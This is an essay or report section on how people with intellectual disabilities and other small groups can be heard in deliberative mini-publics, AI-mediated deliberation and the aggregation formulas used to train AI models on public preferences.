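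The Committee says people must be able to get support even if their way of communicating is "understood by very few people". This is fair, since a mother may be the only person who can tell her son's bored noise from his frightened one. But facilitated communication did so much damage in the same situation. One precaution would be to film the person's reactions and have two people who know him well write down what they think he wants before discussing it. If they agree, they could still both be wrong, but neither will have simply adopted the other's view.

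A developer should be slow to put anyone in this group. Wilmot and MacFadyen interviewed a woman whose communication difficulties had led people, including professionals, to assume wrongly that she had an intellectual disability. She told them, "I am able to share my thoughts, though not through speech."

### Time and money

This work takes time. Bångsbo and colleagues visited each participant at home three times and gave staff two days of training in Talking Mats. Staff kept leaving, so the researchers had to recruit more. Participants' health and energy declined, and data are missing for 24% of them after the first care conversation and 35% after the second.

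Finding people can take longer than interviewing them. Wilmot and MacFadyen recruited mainly through disability organizations, which wanted to vet the study, often at board level, before researchers could contact their members. This protects members from careless researchers, but it also lets the organizations decide whether members hear about the study. For the follow-up, the centre saved time by going back to ten people it already knew. A developer could similarly keep a standing panel, though its members would gradually become experienced research participants and less like everybody else.

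If each visit took two members of staff half a day, including travel, a developer would need 100 working days to visit 50 people twice, not counting the time to design cards and analyse answers. Even if the 50 were a random sample, the result could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. It would still be more informative than a simulation, since even the best language model that Bang and colleagues tested had larger errors on populations with little presence online. People can also photograph things around them, such as a locked cupboard, which a model can't do.

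Other adjustments take very little effort. MacFadyen and Wilmot kept interviews to an hour and paid most people their $50 in cash, because some had trouble reading or using a computer. Before starting, they had each person practise refusing to answer. One woman chose to say "skip", and did so when asked about her income and how she managed her money.

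## What happens to quieter people when a group deliberates?

Derek could choose between the cards about the drum kit without persuading anyone. Many people who want the public to shape AI would ask him to do something harder, which is to sit with strangers, listen to evidence, and help the group agree on a recommendation.

Deliberation usually takes place in a mini-public, a small group chosen by lottery to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. One kind is the citizens' jury, which the American Ned Crosby invented in the 1970s because he thought opinion polls failed to capture the real will of the people. As *Disability and deliberative democracy* (Raisio, Valkama and Peltola, 2013) describes it, organizers choose up to about 24 people who collectively resemble the population and bring them together for three to five days. The jurors question expert witnesses, talk in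 small groups and as a whole, and write a declaration, which they present to the press. The officials responsible are then supposed to reply.

Deliberation suits questions about AI because few people have settled views on how a chatbot should behave. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of which rules the public would accept. A poll on whether chatbots should send disabled people to their carers would mostly collect first thoughts. Jurors could change their minds after a morning with a carer, an engineer and somebody like Derek.

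But a mini-public has very few seats. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", the difficulty of giving everyone an equal say, including as many people as possible and having them think carefully, all at once. Mini-publics give up mass participation, so a lot depends on who gets a seat and whether they can make themselves heard.

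### Twenty-four chairs

If 2% of adults have an intellectual disability, a fair lottery for 24 seats would choose none of them 62% of the time, and two or more of them only 8% of the time.

Real lotteries are less fair because most people ignore the invitation. If 5% of people in general volunteer but only 1% of people with intellectual disabilities do, a group that makes up 2% of the population makes up only 0.4% of the volunteers. A random draw of 24 volunteers would then include none of them about 91% of the time. A lottery of household addresses can also leave out people in hospitals, prisons and care homes. If Derek shared a group home with five others, the six of them might share one entry in the lottery.

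Organizers use quotas to correct for uneven volunteering, but usually only for traits such as age, gender, ethnicity and region. For a 24-member Scottish jury on medical decisions, the organizers also tried to vary health literacy and include people with long-term conditions, according to Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Citizens' Jury*. But a general quota for disability or ill health could be filled entirely by people with asthma or back pain.

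Choosing a topic that concerns a group doesn't ensure that the group is heard either. *Introduction of consumer directed care in residential care settings for older people* (2018) describes an Australian jury of twelve members of the public that considered how care homes should treat residents with dementia. The jury in *An Australian community jury to consider case-finding for dementia* had ten community members aged 50 to 70. Both juries could reasonably say what the public wanted, but neither gave people with dementia a way to speak for themselves.

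The simplest remedy is over-recruitment. An organizer could reserve three of the 24 seats for people with intellectual disabilities, about six times their share of the population. This would be hard to defend if the jury only counted votes, but it is easier to defend in a discussion because, as Mansbridge argues, a disadvantaged group usually needs more than one member present.

### The right way to talk

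In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that including people in a discussion doesn't make them equal in it. Listeners tend to find calm, general, well-reasoned speech the most credible, and people with education and status have had more practice at it. Sanders wanted deliberation to include more testimony, in which people describe their own situation without having to frame it as an argument about the common good. Raisio and colleagues quote her hope that people who usually dominate would "learn to hear the perspectives of others."

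The philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed adding three kinds of communication to argument. Greeting acknowledges the other people present before anyone disagrees with them. Rhetoric includes humour, emotion and images. Narrative lets listeners learn what a situation is like for someone else. Derek could do all three by shaking hands, getting cross, and passing round a photograph of the chair where he waits while his sister talks to the bank. But a chairperson who writes down only reasons might thank him and record none of this.

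Nancy Fraser, another philosopher, doubted that a single shared forum could be fair in an unequal society. She argued that subordinate groups also need separate publics, where they can work out their interests and find words for them. Feminists, for example, popularized the term "sexual harassment" before most institutions recognized the problem. Women who knew the term could use it to complain about treatment that had previously seemed like bad luck with a particular boss.

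The older ideal of reasoned argument can be defended, because a vivid story may describe an unusual case, and a jury that never questions stories could write a bad rule for everyone else. But Young wanted to keep argument and supplement it. The older ideal also doesn't easily accommodate people who can't meet its cognitive demands. Raisio and colleagues report two responses that the political theorist Stacy Clifford identified. One is that these people are too few to affect a decision's legitimacy, which would excuse leaving out almost any small group. The other is to let guardians or experts represent them, which brings back the problems with proxies.

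### Who gets the floor

Sanders's complaint can be tested by measuring how long each person speaks. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) put 470 people into 94 groups of five. They randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether the group had to decide by majority or unanimously. Participants knew they would later earn money by doing a task, and each group had to agree on a fair way to share it. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, while the researchers recorded each person on a separate track.

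The table shows the share of the conversation that the average man and the average woman took in mixed groups. An equal share would be 20%.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: men | Majority rule: women | Unanimity: men | Unanimity: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

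Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60% as much as the average man in her group. When decisions had to be unanimous, most of the gap closed, and what remained could have been due to chance. But lone men also spoke more under unanimity, doing almost 29% of the talking. Karpowitz and colleagues think people take a unanimity rule as a sign that the group needs everybody's voice, and majority rule as a sign that it can ignore some people.

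Members who talked more were more likely to be named the most influential person in the group. In related work, *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, found that women suffered more from interruptions when they were few and groups decided by majority rule. Both the women themselves and others then saw them as less influential.

The participants were all white and non-Hispanic, and the experiment didn't test disability. Still, putting one disabled person on a jury that decides by majority looks like a bad arrangement. Requiring unanimity might help that person speak, although it could also pressure them to give in at the end. An organizer could ask the jury to aim for unanimity and let anyone who still disagrees record a dissent.

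Evidence from Deliberative Polls is more encouraging. In this kind of mini-public, a random sample of people read balanced briefing papers, talk in moderated small groups and question experts. They fill in anonymous questionnaires before and after, and don't have to reach agreement. Researchers pooled 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants, to see whether groups moved toward the opinions their more advantaged members held at the start. They compared men with women, and people with more education or income with people who had less.

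Groups moved toward the advantaged members' view between 44.7% and 48.5% of the time, depending on the kind of advantage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average group movement toward or away from that view was at most 0.015. Individuals changed their views by about 0.2 on average, but advantaged members moved toward the others at least as much as the others moved toward them.

The two sets of results are compatible because Karpowitz and colleagues measured who talked and who seemed influential, while the polling researchers measured what people thought afterwards. Someone who speaks briefly can still make an important point, and someone may stay silent because another person has already made theirs. Deliberative Polls have moderators, prepared evidence and private answers, whereas the experimental groups had to reach a joint decision without a moderator. Good design probably explains some of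 the difference in results, but the groups differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which feature helped.

A Deliberative Poll can also miss when Derek goes unheard, because the researchers tracked opinions only on questions that the organizers had written in advance. If he never manages to explain why he hates being sent to his carer, and the questionnaire doesn't cover it, the results will show no domination. A citizens' jury has moderators, like a Deliberative Poll, but its members must also agree on a text, so neither body of evidence fits it exactly.

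### Meeting separately first

One way to apply Fraser's idea is enclave deliberation, in which people from a disadvantaged group meet by themselves before they join everyone else. Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond gave it "two cheers" in a 2009 article, arguing that organizers should build such meetings into public forums. The later experiment on gender offers some support, since women talked longer in all-women groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority. Men showed no significant benefit from meeting without women.

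The main worry is polarization. Like-minded people who talk only to each other may end up with more extreme versions of their views. Derek and his friends, for example, might conclude that a chatbot should never mention carers to anyone. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar best known for this warning, still thought enclaves might be the only way for some views to develop and be heard. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond thought good design could avoid the worst effects. For instance, the organizer could invite a man who had lost his savings to a swindler, and hold the joint meeting soon afterwards.

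An enclave also prepares people for the joint meeting. Derek would arrive with three or four people he knew, some agreed points and symbols for expressing them. The others might still outvote him, but they would be less likely to mistake his view for a grievance only he held.

EU-CIEMBLY, a research project funded by the European Union, is trying several of these remedies. It focuses on intersectionality, the way disadvantages such as disability, poverty and migration status combine. An assembly could meet separate quotas for disabled people and migrants without including any disabled migrants. The Joint Research Centre's *EU-CIEMBLY Project* describes plans for three pilots, a local one in Colchester in England, a national one in Cyprus and a transnational one online.

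*Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026), from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reports that affected communities helped set the agenda in the Colchester pilot, which ended in early 2026. The online pilot uses an enclave for people whose housing is insecure. The project trains facilitators to value different ways of communicating, notice differences in power and examine their own assumptions. It recommends practical support, such as childcare and transport, and repeated checks on how participants are doing.

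These are sensible ideas, and setting the agenda addresses a problem that equal speaking time cannot. But CORDIS reports the design and recommendations, with no figures on who spoke or whose proposals survived. The pilots also combine many changes, so even a very successful one wouldn't show which changes a developer should pay for, such as facilitators or taxis.

### What happened when disabled people were the jurors

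Raisio and colleagues studied a jury of disabled people that Finland's national programme for disability services held in 2011. The organizers contacted every juror beforehand to ask what they needed, and provided interpreters, assistants and equipment. They also moved the meetings between two cities to share out the travelling.

Twenty-two people applied for the jury. The organizers chose ten, including both applicants with intellectual disabilities, but those two and one other person didn't take part. Two substitutes brought the jury to nine, none of whom had an intellectual disability. Raisio and colleagues call this absence the most important matter for future work, and suggest starting with a jury only for people with intellectual disabilities.

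The nine jurors who took part generally felt heard, and one of the quieter ones thought the facilitators had perhaps drawn people out too much. But inequalities remained. A juror with a visual impairment had trouble telling who was speaking. Two jurors thought the panel's moderator was too strict, though Raisio and colleagues suspect sign-language interpretation may have lost some of her tone. Another juror felt that people who looked "more disabled" had more say. One juror who had trouble understanding a woman with a speech impairment reminded himself that she had as much right to be heard as he did, and made himself concentrate on her words.

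The jury had some influence too. One municipality passed an initiative on open government, and the regional bishopric began checking whether its parishes were accessible. Six months later, the organizers invited the jurors back to hear what had happened.

Other juries have included people with learning disabilities, the British term for intellectual disabilities. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, members of the self-advocacy organization People First formed a jury on human and civil rights in Edinburgh in 2011. They heard from professionals and from witnesses who had learning difficulties themselves, and took their recommendations to the City Chambers.

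The most thoroughly adapted example is the jury in the Scottish Learning Disabilities Observatory's *Research Voices* (2021). The observatory worked with Talking Mats, the organization behind the picture-based method of the same name, to find out how people with learning disabilities could influence health research. The jurors developed the question themselves because the organizers wanted them to set their own agenda. The observatory's *Choosing a Jury Question* describes splitting this task into three phases to make it less overwhelming.

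Before the jury began, its members attended five workshops to get to know each other and practise deliberating. They then met for five full days, heard eight expert witnesses and produced ten recommendations. The witnesses had to present their evidence in an accessible form, which took them a long time. Jurors reported feeling more confident about communicating, especially in skills they had practised in the workshops.

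The observatory concluded that people with learning disabilities can deliberate on complex issues with the right support, but reported that some jurors struggled to challenge other people's views or find consensus on the spot. This isn't surprising if they have spent much of their lives getting into trouble for disagreeing. The observatory recommends practising these skills in advance and giving some jurors more time alone with a supporter. An organizer could also let everyone place their cards on a mat privately before the discussion starts, so that they can express a view without having to contradict a friend.

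The observatory was evaluating its own project, so a more independent evaluation would be useful. But it was open about what went wrong, and the approach has been used again. *Inclusive peer review*, by Henderson, Croydon and colleagues, describes an adapted jury of 16 adults with mild to moderate learning disabilities who considered how people like them could help review academic papers.

For dementia, the closest recent example is a workshop rather than a jury. The Alzheimer's Society's *World Café report* (2026) describes people with dementia, carers and relatives speaking directly to policymakers drawing up a new dementia care plan for England. Participants didn't have to debate for days or remember last week's evidence. The disadvantage is that the policymakers, not the participants, decide how to combine what they heard.

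Preparation takes longer than most AI developers would expect. Research Voices had 18 months, and Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, describes spending six months building relationships before the main work. Some of the support has a precedent in the 2026 Global Citizens' Assembly, which is about food and climate. DemocracyNext's *Does Multilingualism in Citizens Assemblies Work* reports that each of its 105 members has a "community host" who helps with translation and technology. An assembly that can provide this help to someone who speaks only Swahili could also provide a companion for Derek.

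### A mediator that doesn't interrupt

Software could remove the competition for speaking time. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published an experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the mediator, explain how it works.

Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might support. A reward model then uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the group the winner or several leading drafts. The members rank what they see and criticize the winning statement. The system then repeats the process to produce a revised version.

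About 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The groups also ended up less divided. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly by how many people held them, and the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that.

Participants never spoke to each other, so nobody could interrupt and slow writers didn't have to fight for a turn. But they did have to write, and Tessler and colleagues warn that if the reward model misreads people who struggle to express their views, the result may unfairly favour the more articulate. They suggest showing people the model's predictions so they can correct them. Derek could do this if someone turned the drafts into cards. They also suggest that an AI coach could help people put their views into words, though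 they acknowledge the risk of manipulation. Given the history of facilitated communication, a developer should want to check whether the words are the person's own.

The experiment used groups of up to five, so a lone dissenter made up at least a fifth of the group. For 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues propose starting with 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. If 20 of the 1,000 shared Derek's view, random seating would usually leave each of them alone or nearly alone at a table. Seated together, they would fill two tables and could write two statements in their own terms, though both statements could still be lost in the next two rounds.

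Ordinary language models do less well with large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarizing Americans' opinions and scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person. For two topics, tariffs and how AI changes life, the study used 1,000 opinions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. The summaries represented those who said yes less well, with scores lower by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For randomly chosen groups, the difference was at most 0.002.

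The gaps are small, and a short summary can't include everything. A smaller model did the scoring, and its ratings correlated only moderately with people's own, at about 0.48. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are also no longer the best available. But the researchers noticed that people who felt they were in a minority tended to express themselves less confidently or clearly, which made them easier to overlook. A summary can therefore repeat the problem Sanders saw in meetings, even without a meeting.

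Some successors deliberately favour the majority. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) instructs a model to summarize everyone's opinions while "respecting the decision of the majority". The model must include substantive arguments from all "valid" opinions, so minorities can still influence the wording. But Derek won't influence even the wording if a filter treats his three words and a symbol as invalid.

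*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that training an AI mediator to maximize consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. A group that remains split over whether chatbots should mention carers has learned that its members disagree, and a statement that everyone can accept might hide that disagreement. One safeguard would be to publish the dissenting statements beside the agreed one and have the people who disagreed check them.

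*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because the Habermas Machine still requires people to read, write and keep coming back. Derek would be glad to avoid the reading, but his representative would be a simulated participant, with the weaknesses simulations have shown so far, and it would be making new arguments in his name. He would at least need to choose it, see what it had said in a form he could follow, and be able to dismiss it.

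### Assemblies on AI

The Collective Intelligence Project has run what it calls Alignment Assemblies since 2023. One of them, with Anthropic, produced the public's constitution. In another, with OpenAI as its "committed audience", about 1,000 Americans spent two weeks proposing and ranking risks that AI developers should test for. The news site Democracy Technologies reports that OpenAI welcomed the findings but didn't name specific steps it would take.

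Democracy Technologies also points out that these exercises don't meet the usual standards for a citizens' assembly. They took place entirely online, focused on the United States and had an uncertain effect. Divya Siddarth, one of the project's founders, says the aim was to show that public involvement was possible rather than spend ten years designing a perfect process.

Meta's Community Forums come closer, because they use Deliberative Polling. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 6,342 participants in the 2022 forum and 1,529 in the 2023 forum on generative AI. Together, the forums covered 32 countries. Goyal and colleagues measure whether discussion changes who agrees with whom or moves everyone in the same direction. That would reveal changes that an average hides, but only among people who could join an online discussion and answer the questionnaires.

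The newest effort, the Citizens' Track on AI, is campaigning to make community assemblies part of international AI governance. It aims for everyone affected by a community's decisions about AI to inform those decisions. Its listed supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly, as well as groups for women and young people. None of the listed supporters is recognizably a disabled people's organization. In September 2026 the campaign held workshops, online and in the United States, to design a toolkit that communities can use to run their own assemblies. Including reserved seats, companions and preparatory sessions in the toolkit would be much easier at that stage than after hundreds of communities had adopted it.

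## How can the way answers are combined erase or protect a small group?

An organizer can reserve three of the 24 seats at a meeting for a small group. When a developer collects answers from a thousand people who never meet, the developer uses a formula to combine them. Derek could get through recruitment, instructions and data cleaning, choose the reply he really wants, and still have no effect on the trained model because of that formula.

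### Ten people in a thousand

Collective Constitutional AI had 1,002 participants. A perfectly random sample of that size would include about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. For a group that makes up 0.1%, it would include one member on average, and about 37% of the time it would include none (0.999^1002 ≈ 0.37).

Ten people can alert a developer to a problem, but ten is too few to measure how common it is. If five of them preferred Reply B about the drum kit, the true share in the group could easily be anywhere between 20% and 80%. Not everyone answers every question, which shrinks the sample further. Huang and colleagues collected 38,252 votes. Even if all of them had gone to the 275 statements that passed moderation, each statement would have averaged about 139 votes, with only one or two from the ten people.

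The usual remedy is over-sampling, which means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population. A developer could recruit 100 people from the 1% group and 900 others, cutting the group's margin of error from about 31 percentage points to about ten. To estimate what the whole population thinks, the developer would then weight each answer from the group by 0.1 and every other answer by 1.1, so that the group again makes up 1% of the total.

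That is the right way to describe public opinion, but it removes most of the benefit if the developer then trains one reward model on the weighted answers. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how much a group's share of the data matters, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with conflicting preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices correctly 67% of the time and the second's 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the first group and fell to 42%, worse than chance, for the second. Compared with the ten-to-one split, equal group sizes therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points for the first group and raised it by 28 for the second.

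Developers can also give more weight to the answers of an underrepresented group. If only two of the expected ten people take part, counting each of them five times restores the group's share. But if one of them misreads a question, half of the group's recorded opinion on that question comes from the mistake.

### What a comparison leaves out

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score, r, and converts two scores into the probability that a person will prefer one reply to the other:

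P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices in the data.

Suppose 100 people compare a long answer with a short one. Ninety-five of them can follow both, and would rate the long answer 9 out of 10 and the short one 8. The other five can't use the long answer, and would rate it 0 and the short one 8. The developer sees only the vote of 95 to 5, not the ratings. The reward model therefore scores the long answer higher by the natural logarithm of 95/5, or about 2.94, which is a strong preference for length.

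The long answer has the higher average rating here, 8.55 to 8. But if the 95 had rated it only 8.2, the short answer would have had the higher average, 8 to 7.79, and the vote would still have been 95 to 5. The developer can't tell from the comparisons which of these situations it is in.

Further training can exaggerate the result. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a formula for an idealized case in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how voting theory applies to training AI. Under this formula, the reward gap multiplies the odds of the long answer by 19 at a training strength of 1, and by 19², or 361, at a strength of 2. A model that began by giving both answers equally often would then give the short one 5% of the time at strength 1 and 0.3% at strength 2.

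*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as whether a person can read the long answer. Its example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. After training on users' choices, the chatbot would mention the grant less often. This would be slightly more convenient for most students, but some poorer ones might never learn how they could afford college.

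Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule, provided the model can give each reply any score. A reply's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other replies. According to Halpern and colleagues, the rule favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. That can help a minority if its favourite is everyone else's second choice.

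However, the winner can depend on how many versions of each reply the developer includes. Suppose 90 out of 100 people rank "Ask your carer" first, a reply that gives the price of the drum kit and offers to talk it over second, and a reply that gives only the price third. The other ten rank the price with the offer first, the price alone second, and "Ask your carer" third. "Ask your carer" beats each rival by 90 to 10, so it scores 0.9. The price with the offer scores (0.1 + 1) / 2 = 0.55, because ten people prefer it to "Ask your carer" and everyone prefers it to the price alone.

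Now the developer adds eight paraphrases of the reply that gives only the price. "Ask your carer" still scores 0.9. Everyone prefers the reply that gives the price with the offer to all nine price-only replies, so it scores (0.1 + 9) / 10 = 0.91 and wins, although nobody has changed their mind.

Halpern and colleagues regard near-duplicate replies as a natural problem for reward models, because language models tend to produce many of them. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that resemble many others. The developer then has to decide which replies count as similar, and software might treat "Ask your carer" and "You could ask your carer" as the same reply, even though to Derek the first is an order and the second is a suggestion.

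People waver when they don't have a strong preference, so real comparisons can contain a little more information than the vote of 95 to 5 suggests. If the 95 chose the long answer only 60% of the time, that answer would win 57% of comparisons overall, and the reward gap would be 0.28. Many developers discard this information by taking a majority vote on each pair before training, so 57% and 95% both count as a simple win. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win.

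There is some evidence that keeping disagreement in the ratings is better. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies, then trained models on the ratings in several ways. Training on every rating reduced toxic language about 53% more than training on majority verdicts did. Part of the advantage may come from training on more ratings, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily give any particular minority what it wants.

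Developers could also collect more information from each person. With one comparison per person, they can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split between two passionate halves. According to Halpern and colleagues, they can with two comparisons per person, under certain mathematical conditions. Halpern and colleagues also mention that the time people take to choose can reveal how strongly they feel. A developer who relied on this could badly misread Derek, who takes a long time because he has to find the right symbol.

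### Twenty voters out of a thousand

Collective Constitutional AI used votes on written statements rather than comparisons, and scored them with a formula designed to stop a majority from simply outvoting everyone else. For each group of like-minded voters, the software estimates the share who agree with a statement. Group-aware consensus is the product of these shares:

GAC = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

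If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large group agree with a statement, average agreement is 50%, but the group-aware consensus score is only 0.09. In Collective Constitutional AI, a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included in the public's constitution.

In an invented example, 1,000 people vote on the statement "The AI should tell disabled people to check with their carer before spending money." The voters form two opinion groups, one of 600 and one of 400. Twenty voters are disabled, 12 in the larger group and 8 in the smaller. All 20 reject the statement, but 90% of the other voters in each group accept it.

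In the larger group, 90% of 588 people is about 529, so approval is 529/600, or 0.882. In the smaller group, 90% of 392 is about 353, and 353/400 is also 0.882. The score is 0.882 × 0.882 = 0.78, and the statement goes into the constitution. By voting together, the 20 could only lower approval in each group from 90% to 88.2%.

If the software had put the 20 in their own group, the score would have been 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0. Programs often smooth small counts, for instance by adding one imaginary vote for and one against. Approval among the 20 would then be 1/22, and the score would be about 0.04, still far too low.

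The same votes produce a score of 0.78 or almost zero, depending on how the software groups the voters. Polis, the voting site that Huang and colleagues used, maps voters in two dimensions by their overall voting pattern and then divides the map into clusters. It found two in their data. Twenty people who vote like their neighbours on the map about free speech and political bias, and differ from them only about carers, will probably stay in their neighbours' clusters. The formula protects minorities that disagree with everyone else on many issues, and disabled people may not be such a minority.

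The number of groups also affects the score. A statement with 90% approval in every group scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four, so it would pass the cut-off with three groups but fail with four.

### Other ways to combine the answers

The 100 people who compared the long and short answers make a useful test for other methods. All of them rate the short answer 8. Ninety-five rate the long answer 9, and five rate it 0. The table shows how often each group would get the long answer if every method worked perfectly.

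| Method | The 95 get the long answer | The five get the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | Always | Always |
| Maximizing the worst-off group's reward | Never | Never |
| Maximizing the total, with no group losing more than two points | 25% of the time | 25% of the time |
| Jury learning, with two of 12 seats reserved for the five | Never | Never |
| Copying the full distribution of choices | 95% of the time | 95% of the time |
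| Personalization | Always | Never |

Nash learning comes from an effort to serve people better on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, argue that ordinary RLHF trains a model for a "mythical user" whose preferences best fit everyone's pooled comparisons. They measure the harm as distortion, which is the best average satisfaction a model could have achieved divided by the average it did achieve. With only one comparison per person, some distortion is unavoidable, and in the worst case it is at least (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β), where β measures how reliably people choose what they like better. At β = 5, a person almost always picks a perfect answer over a worthless one, and the bound is about 2.5.

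Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning's worst case matches the bound, while the worst case for RLHF can grow exponentially with β. But if one answer beats every other by majority vote, Nash learning always gives that answer, so the five people who can't use the long answer gain nothing from this better guarantee.

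#### Looking after the worst-off

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains one model to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst:

maximize the smallest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ

R₁ is the average reward that the model's replies earn from the first group, and the other groups' rewards are defined the same way. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model also applies. The software starts with several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then finds the group with the lowest reward, adjusts the language model in that group's favour, and checks again which group has the lowest reward.

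In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. In larger experiments, GPT-4 compared each trained model's replies with the original model's. On one dataset, MaxMin-RLHF won 60% of the time by the smaller group's standards, compared with 45% for a single reward model trained on data in which that group was outnumbered ten to one. Balancing the two groups in the data achieved 52%. On two other datasets, MaxMin-RLHF beat balanced data by only two or three points, which could be due to chance with 50 test prompts.

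Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also trained separate reward models, using 60 simulated raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. However, the single reward model they compared against was right only 46.9% of the time overall, so it was easy to beat.

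Practical problems include unstable training and the computing needed for several reward models, as *MPO* (2025) points out. Scores from different groups' models also aren't automatically comparable, because adding ten to every score in a reward model changes none of its predictions. Someone has to decide what counts as being equally badly off before the software can find the worst-off group.

The method can also leave everyone else worse off. In the example, the 95 lose a total of 95 points to spare the five a loss of 40. That is easy to defend if the five would otherwise be unable to use a public service, but much harder if they just dislike long answers.

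In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that maximizes total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. The long answer leaves each of the five people eight points worse off, so if average harm is limited to two points, the model can give that answer up to a quarter of the time. They show that this kind of problem is mathematically tractable if each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the replies. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case of this problem.

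When reports of harm affect the outcome, people have a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe rules that remove this incentive, such as counting only which reply each person prefers on each question, or picking one participant at random and following their preferences. But these rules ignore the five's best argument, which is that they care much more than everyone else does.

#### Choosing a jury

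*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has the developer decide openly whose judgments should count. The software first learns to predict how each annotator would judge a new item, such as an online comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example 12 people of whom two must be disabled. The software repeatedly draws juries of annotators that fit this description, predicts their verdicts, averages them within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

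A 12-person jury with two seats reserved for the five would give the long answer an average rating of (10 × 9 + 2 × 0) / 12 = 7.5 and the short one 8, so the short one would win. With only one reserved seat, the long answer would win by 8.25 to 8. The developer must therefore defend a specific number of seats, which is uncomfortable but better than letting the number depend on who signed up.

Ali and colleagues say the approach recovers minority views that majority voting loses. Its jurors are still simulated, but each is based on a real person's judgments of similar items. The developer needs enough of those judgments from disabled people to fill the seats, and must record which annotators are disabled. If no annotator uses picture symbols, the software cannot select a juror who does.

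#### Keeping the disagreement

A developer could instead try to preserve the whole range of answers. Wu and Bodhwani write one version of this goal as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), meaning the model gives each answer y to question x about as often as people in group g do. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that even training designed to respect diversity can end up with a single target reply when several were acceptable.

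Matching the distribution works well for a model that predicts survey results. In a chatbot, it means that each person gets a long or short answer at random. The five people who need the short answer get it only one time in 20, and 95% of the short answers go to people who would have preferred the long one. A chatbot could instead present every reasonable view in one reply. That may be ideal for a question about politics, but the reply is likely to be long, and the five people need a short one. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found none that met their criteria for testing whether a model covers the range of views within a subgroup.

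The distribution can still be useful during training. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range is a sign that hidden context affects the score, and a cautious developer can judge replies by the low end of their ranges.

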